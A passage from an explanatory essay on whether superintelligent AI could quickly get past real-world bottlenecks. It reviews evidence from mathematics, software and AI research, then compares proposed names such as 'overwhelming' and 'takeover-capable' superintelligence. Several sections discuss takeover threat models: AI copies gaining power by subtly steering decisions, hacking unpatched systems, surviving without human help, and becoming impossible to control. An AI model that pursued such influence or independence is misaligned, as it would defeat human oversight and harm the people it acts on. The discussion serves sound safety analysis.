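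A computer check doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking, or whether the answer matters. People also have to understand a proof before they can build on it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Human understanding is a bottleneck if the aim is to advance what people know, but it would limit an AI much less if the AI used its own proofs to find more.

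It is also hard to tell how much of the thinking was new. OpenAI said in an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in computing at its public prices. Each solution came with a Lean check. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The $2,000 therefore leaves out some earlier human work.

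Mathematics is better evidence about the value of extra thinking than about whether greater intelligence can get past bottlenecks, because the AI had no slow experiment to get around.

### Software

Programmers don't need a laboratory either, but before a program is useful, people have to review it, decide to release it and choose to use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied this process among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

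Developers who used all three kinds of tool in the study wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many *commits* (recorded bundles of changes) and 2.5 times as many requests to merge their changes into a project. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as many versions.

Demirer and colleagues found that this pattern fits a σ of 0.25 (ρ = −3) between the code that reaches each stage and the human effort there. If code and effort have equal weight at a stage, its output can rise by at most 26%, however much code arrives. If code has nine-tenths of the weight, output can rise to at most about 2.2 times its original level.

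They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months after launch did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which.

These ceilings apply to tools that leave later steps to people. In the model, a tool that helps near the end of the process raises releases more than an equally powerful one at the start, because fewer human stages remain. The findings are consistent with this. Autocomplete, which only suggests code as a developer types, raised releases by 10%, while agents that also help to prepare and describe changes raised them by 20%. An AI that could reliably do every stage by itself would face no such ceiling. The study therefore shows that much better code-writing adds little while people do the other stages, but it doesn't show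 that people will always have to do them.

The study doesn't cover most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. If a developer used AI to make releases much better but not more frequent, the release figures would barely change.

### AI research

In AI research, the other scarce inputs include chips, data and human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself if these outside inputs stopped growing. In their model it can if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

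$$\text{return to research} \times \text{gain in research effort} \times \text{gain in capability} > 1.$$

The *return to research* compares growth in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. The *gain in capability* is how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve. They estimate it at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The *gain in research effort* is how much one extra point on the index adds to research. For the three numbers to multiply to more than 1, this last one must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15% a point.

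AI's boost to engineers' productivity has grown by an estimated 9% or so for each point that models have gained in score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, compounded. A rate of 15% a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

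The estimate is probably too high, because it relies on people's reports of their own productivity and on tasks that make up only part of research. Other technical workers have reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. But an average over 16 points can also understate the current gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but could become so soon.

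This is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, because AI can speed up research considerably without causing an acceleration that would continue if companies stopped adding chips and staff. They are adding both, and the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing that process needs, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would be rapid, then slow down until AI learned to improve the other process. They think such growth spurts are likely, since AI will probably help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources.

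AI research could produce similarly uneven gains. AI systems might rapidly get better at the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms and at other easily checked work, such as mathematics, but improve more slowly at everything else because suitable data is lacking. An intelligence explosion of this kind could run for some time without producing a system much better at planning drug trials. It might still help indirectly, for example if the AI found a way for models to learn from much less data.

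## Names proposed for the stronger idea

People would probably call an AI superintelligent if it improved rapidly at mathematics and algorithms, even if it could do little to speed up a drug trial. The word has become so broad that Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes superintelligence as a theoretical stage at which machines surpass people in every domain, then quotes the US order that applies the name to existing AI. RobertM meant something much stronger than either, and offered to use a better name if anyone had one. LessWrong users and others have suggested several that might fit.

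### Overwhelming and moderate superintelligence

Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" in a post that refers to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He meant an AI that is "overwhelmingly superhuman compared to humanity" as a whole, not just to the cleverest person. He was most directly worried about this kind of AI and any AI that could quickly turn itself into one. An overwhelming superintelligence could out-plan all of humanity, and it would push any small mismatch between its goals and ours to an extreme.

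Raemon expected that most of the AIs people want to discuss will be fairly general, fairly superintelligent and fairly well aligned, and "superintelligence" is the obvious word for them. Anyone who insists that it means only the extreme case will keep having to correct others. He thought it safer to give a specific idea a clunky name, because people won't want to use it in casual conversation and so are less likely to stretch its meaning. This is plausible, although "overwhelming" isn't especially clunky.

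He contrasted this with "careful moderate superintelligence", in which developers run many controlled copies, none of which is threatening by itself, and give them a lot of freedom to act. Raemon worried that these systems might eventually produce an overwhelming superintelligence, or might gradually gain power by staying very useful while subtly influencing decisions. He compared this with what happened to chimpanzees and Neanderthals when they had to share the planet with a slightly smarter species. A commenter replied that the evidence doesn't show Neanderthals were less intelligent. Raemon didn't defend the example strongly, but suggested that modern humans may have been better at sharing innovations, which would have made them smarter as a group.

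The terms "moderate" and "overwhelming" superintelligence describe the dispute over Amodei better than "believes in superintelligence" does. His country of geniuses resembles moderate superintelligence if people keep it under control, whereas RobertM meant something closer to the overwhelming kind. But Amodei also thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it tried, so whether it counts as overwhelming depends on how that word is defined.

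### Whether to give up the old word

One commenter asked why people were giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly. They had only very recently seen anyone use it for AI that beats most people at some specific tasks, and wondered whether a calculator would count by that definition. Another said the word brings to mind something like Superman, who is in a different category from the strongest human, not just slightly stronger. This commenter still favoured a new term, because "super" can also just mean "better" and companies were exploiting that for marketing.

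A third commenter argued most fully against giving up existing terms. They were happy to add words that mark real distinctions, such as "hyperintelligence", but objected to changing vocabulary to stay ahead of hype on social media. They thought this led to ridiculous words that don't help people think, such as "AIdon'tkilleveryoneism", a name for trying to stop AI from killing everyone. In their view, researchers should choose the terms that suit their own work and let others say what they like. But they acknowledged that outsiders with something useful to contribute might not understand a forum that used words in its own way.

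Raemon replied that people who coin technical terms should avoid words that everyone will predictably misunderstand. His example was "meta-honesty", which Yudkowsky defined as being at least as honest as a highly honest person and always being honest about when one would lie. Most people who hear the word will assume it means only the second part. Similarly, if most AI safety researchers end up studying weaker systems and calling them superintelligent, anyone who reserves the word for the extreme case will have trouble talking even to those researchers.

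The defenders are right that the word traditionally meant much more than being good at some tasks. But restoring that meaning wouldn't give RobertM what he wanted, because Bostrom's general definitions don't require a system to surpass humanity as a whole or to get results quickly. People who take the idea very seriously don't agree on a stronger meaning either. One LessWrong writer sets a higher bar than RobertM did, holding that a superintelligence with the right values "directly creates utopia", and that a system that can neither do this nor explain how isn't a superintelligence.

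### Intelligence or defences

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected that an AI needn't be qualitatively smarter than humanity to overwhelm it. Whether it succeeds also depends on how well people have prepared. An AI that can break into any computer with a known security flaw might overwhelm a country that rarely updates its software but fail against one that fixes every flaw within an hour. The AI is equally intelligent in both cases, so "overwhelmingly superintelligent" is a misleading way to describe the difference. Shlegeris suggested "overwhelming, superintelligent AI" for anyone who wants to talk about both properties, though he thought people usually don't want to.

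Raemon answered that this was an advantage of the term. People want to avoid an unfriendly AI that can overwhelm them. They can do that by not building AI above a certain level of power, or by making civilisation more robust, and a term that depends on both the AI's power and civilisation's robustness reminds them of both options.

This is a good defence of a word for danger, but such a word doesn't describe the size of the gap. Raemon seems to have noticed the problem, because he then said he might retract his exact phrasing. He had originally meant an AI so intelligent that humanity would have to change by a similar order of magnitude to keep up, for instance by enhancing human intelligence or by using other powerful AIs to oversee the whole world's security. On that reading, the AI would still be overwhelming after ordinary improvements in defence.

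The term doesn't suit the bypass claim on either reading. Better defences can protect a country from an AI, but they don't change how long the AI would need to find out whether a treatment keeps mice alive for three years.

Other commenters pointed out that the comparison with "humanity" is unclear. People may coordinate only a fraction of their abilities against an AI, so it could win without being smarter than everyone combined. It is also unclear what counts as one AI. If a million copies can work together, it makes more sense to judge them as a group.

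### Names for a larger gap

Shlegeris preferred "galaxy-brained superintelligence", although he called it "kind of a dumb term". He described it as an AI so much better in kind that people can't be confident about what it could achieve, even with limited resources and many constraints. He later used the same name for the level at which trying to control an AI becomes basically hopeless. The two definitions may cover different systems, since people might still be able to switch off an AI whose achievements they couldn't predict. Raemon thought the name could suggest an AI with a galaxy's worth of resources, which is very different from a powerful mind in a datacentre on Earth.

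Shlegeris wanted to distinguish AIs that nobody can control from AIs that could build them. Developers might still be able to stop the second kind from building a successor. He thought it very likely that merely superintelligent AIs could create galaxy-brained ones within months to years if they had the necessary resources or could steal them, but he didn't think this was obvious if their resources were extremely limited. Raemon guessed that Yudkowsky was more confident about this and therefore cared less about the distinction. The disagreement over bottlenecks is similarly about how far intelligence can make up for a shortage of other resources.

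Bostrom had already proposed two less colourful names. One is quality superintelligence, meaning a mind that is much better in kind, which Shlegeris mentioned as an alternative to his own term. The main difficulty is defining "better in kind". A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that people who promise a fundamentally different kind of thinking usually go on to describe ordinary thinking with advantages such as more speed, more memory and many copies. To answer this objection, a supporter would have to name something that people couldn't do even with unlimited time.

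Bostrom also used "strong superintelligence" for a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined. This definition is very close to what Raemon originally meant, and it doesn't depend on anyone's defences. A LessWrong reader suggested that Soares might have had this idea in mind when he wrote about "hard superintelligence" without explaining the phrase. "Strong superintelligence" is probably the best existing name for the size of the gap, but it doesn't specify what the system would achieve.

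Unlike a technical term, "hyperintelligence" has a meaning everybody can roughly guess, but nobody has fixed its threshold. A commenter also warned against repeatedly adopting stronger prefixes, such as "super", "superduper" and "hyper". If companies could stretch the meaning of "super", they could do the same to "hyper".

### Names for what an AI could do

Another commenter proposed "takeover-capable AI". The name refers to the outcome that worries people, and it doesn't imply that an AI would need a different category of intelligence to take over. The commenter observed that individual humans have taken over large parts of the world even though they were smarter than those around them only in fairly limited ways. They often did it by persuading one group after another that it was better off obeying. The objection to "overwhelming" applies here too, since the AI's success would depend on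 people's defences.

*Independence-gaining AGI* is an AI clever enough to survive without further help from people, for example by building a computer that can copy itself and obtain its own energy. The term's proposer found "human-level AI" too vague, because computers in the 1950s were already superhuman at arithmetic but not at chess. With today's internet, such an AI might do intellectual work for money and order circuit boards by post. With 1800s technology, it might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to power a mechanical computer.

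The proposer recognised from these examples that the threshold depends on the equipment available. A fairly modest AI that controls a factory might gain independence, while a much cleverer one without machinery might not. The definition also has no deadline, so an AI that took two centuries to get from a steam engine to a modern chip would still qualify, even though it would have got past very few bottlenecks quickly.

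A reader suggested "out-of-control superintelligence" instead, because it sounds more alarming. The original proposer preferred a term that didn't assume bad intentions, since people might want to discuss an ethical AI that could live independently.

*Transformative AI* is broader still, because Karnofsky defines it only by the size of its impact. AISafety.info gives the example of forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra's "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs. Such a program might transform the economy without being better than an ordinary worker at anything. Raemon thought "transformative AI" was a useful term, but not for what Yudkowsky and Soares were warning about.

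Karnofsky also coined "PASTA", short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". This term is closer to the bypass claim because it is about research. But it covers any AI that can automate research and development, so a system could qualify by following the same steps as human scientists, in the same order and with the same waits between experiments.

### Unpredictable minds and machine gods

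Yudkowsky's term "cognitively uncontainable", from Arbital, describes an AI whose options people can't fully imagine. The term always applies to a particular domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable in chess for a beginner, who can't think of every move it might play but knows that it won't knock the board over. An AI less capable than people can also be uncontainable, so the term can't serve as a name for a large gap in intelligence.

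The strong form of the idea, in which people wouldn't recognise a solution even if they saw it in advance, is more promising. It describes one way a mind might get round an apparent limit, by using facts people don't know. *Strong uncontainability* argues that such surprises are more likely in complicated and poorly understood domains, such as human psychology, than in domains where people know the rules well. For example, even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The entry also treats the apparent absence of aliens as weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, since aliens who had it would have been more likely to reach us.

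So strong uncontainability depends on what people already know about a subject. It also doesn't imply speed, because a strategy that nobody can understand might still take decades to carry out.

"Machine God", the phrase Amodei used with Douthat, mainly suits doubters. It conveys a vast gap and dramatic effects better than the other names, but it exaggerates the claim. A god might break the laws of physics, while people who accept the bypass claim expect only that an AI would find quicker routes within those laws. The name also makes the belief sound religious, which encourages people to dismiss it without examining the arguments.

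### What the names leave out

The table compares the candidates with the three things RobertM wanted to express.

| Name | Size of the gap? | Effect on the world? | Speed of getting past limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming superintelligence | Yes, in Raemon's original sense | It could defeat humanity | No |
| Galaxy-brained superintelligence | Roughly: too large for people to judge its abilities | People couldn't control it, in one of its two senses | No |
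| Quality superintelligence | Much better in kind | No | No |
| Strong superintelligence | Vastly above humanity combined | No | No |
| Hyperintelligence | Only "more than super" | No | No |
| Takeover-capable AI | No | It could take control | No |
| Independence-gaining AGI | No | It could survive without people | No |
| Transformative AI | No | As large as the Industrial Revolution's | Only indirectly, if economic growth speeds up |
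| Cognitively uncontainable AI | No | No, only that people can't foresee its options | No |
| Machine God | Suggests there is no limit | Suggests it could do anything | Suggests instant results, without defining them |

None of the names specifies a speed, and only "Machine God" hints that the AI would get around the limits that hold people back. Suppose an AI is smarter than all of humanity, could seize every government, and uses strategies nobody understands, but still needs eight years of trials to develop the invented medicine. Most of these names would fit this AI, but the bypass claim would be false for that medicine.

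A better adjective probably wouldn't solve this. RobertM asked for a name for an *idea*, but every candidate names a kind of AI. How quickly an AI gets results depends on laboratories, materials and the laws of nature as well as on the AI. If the name included speed, nobody could tell whether the name fit a system until the results arrived, and people would repeat the argument over "overwhelming". "The bypass claim" at least refers to a claim about the world, but it is no more definite about speed.

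### Stating the claims separately

The commenter who disliked the phrase "believes in superintelligence" wanted people to state specific predictions instead. Someone asked them for a short name for the view that an intelligence explosion could plausibly continue well past the level of top human experts without slowing much, and produce technology far beyond human understanding that would crush human technology in a conflict. The commenter replied that they would use that whole description. It combines about three separate claims that a short phrase would hide, and stating them in full lets a listener ask about each one.

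A small calculation supports this. Let *A* be the claim that rapid improvement continues past the top experts, *B* that it leads to technology people can't understand, and *C* that this technology would win a conflict. The probability of all three is

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B).$$

Suppose one person gives these factors as 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, and another gives 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. Both put the whole package at about 34%, so a single question about "superintelligence" wouldn't reveal that their main doubts are about different parts of it. If new evidence established *A*, the first person's figure would rise only to 36%, while the second's would rise to about 86%.

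Another participant defended the original phrase as a reasonable distinction that people can test. They took superintelligence to mean an AI that could do any work a human does at a computer, with no loss of performance. They would consider a forecast wrong if, by its date, engineers and accountants still did anything except take responsibility for mistakes. This is a clear test, but the definition only requires the AI to match people, which most writers would call AGI. If they hadn't spelled out what they meant, this participant and RobertM could both have said they believed in superintelligence and not noticed how little they agreed.

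People will shorten long statements in conversation, and a shared name makes earlier arguments easier to find. That is a good reason to keep a label for the general topic, but a forecast or a law needs the full statement. RobertM's example could become "Within 20 years of the first AI that out-thinks humanity combined, AI will have developed strong nanotechnology, using only the equipment it can buy or build." He and Amodei could each give a probability for that statement and a different one for a matching statement about curing most cancers within a year.
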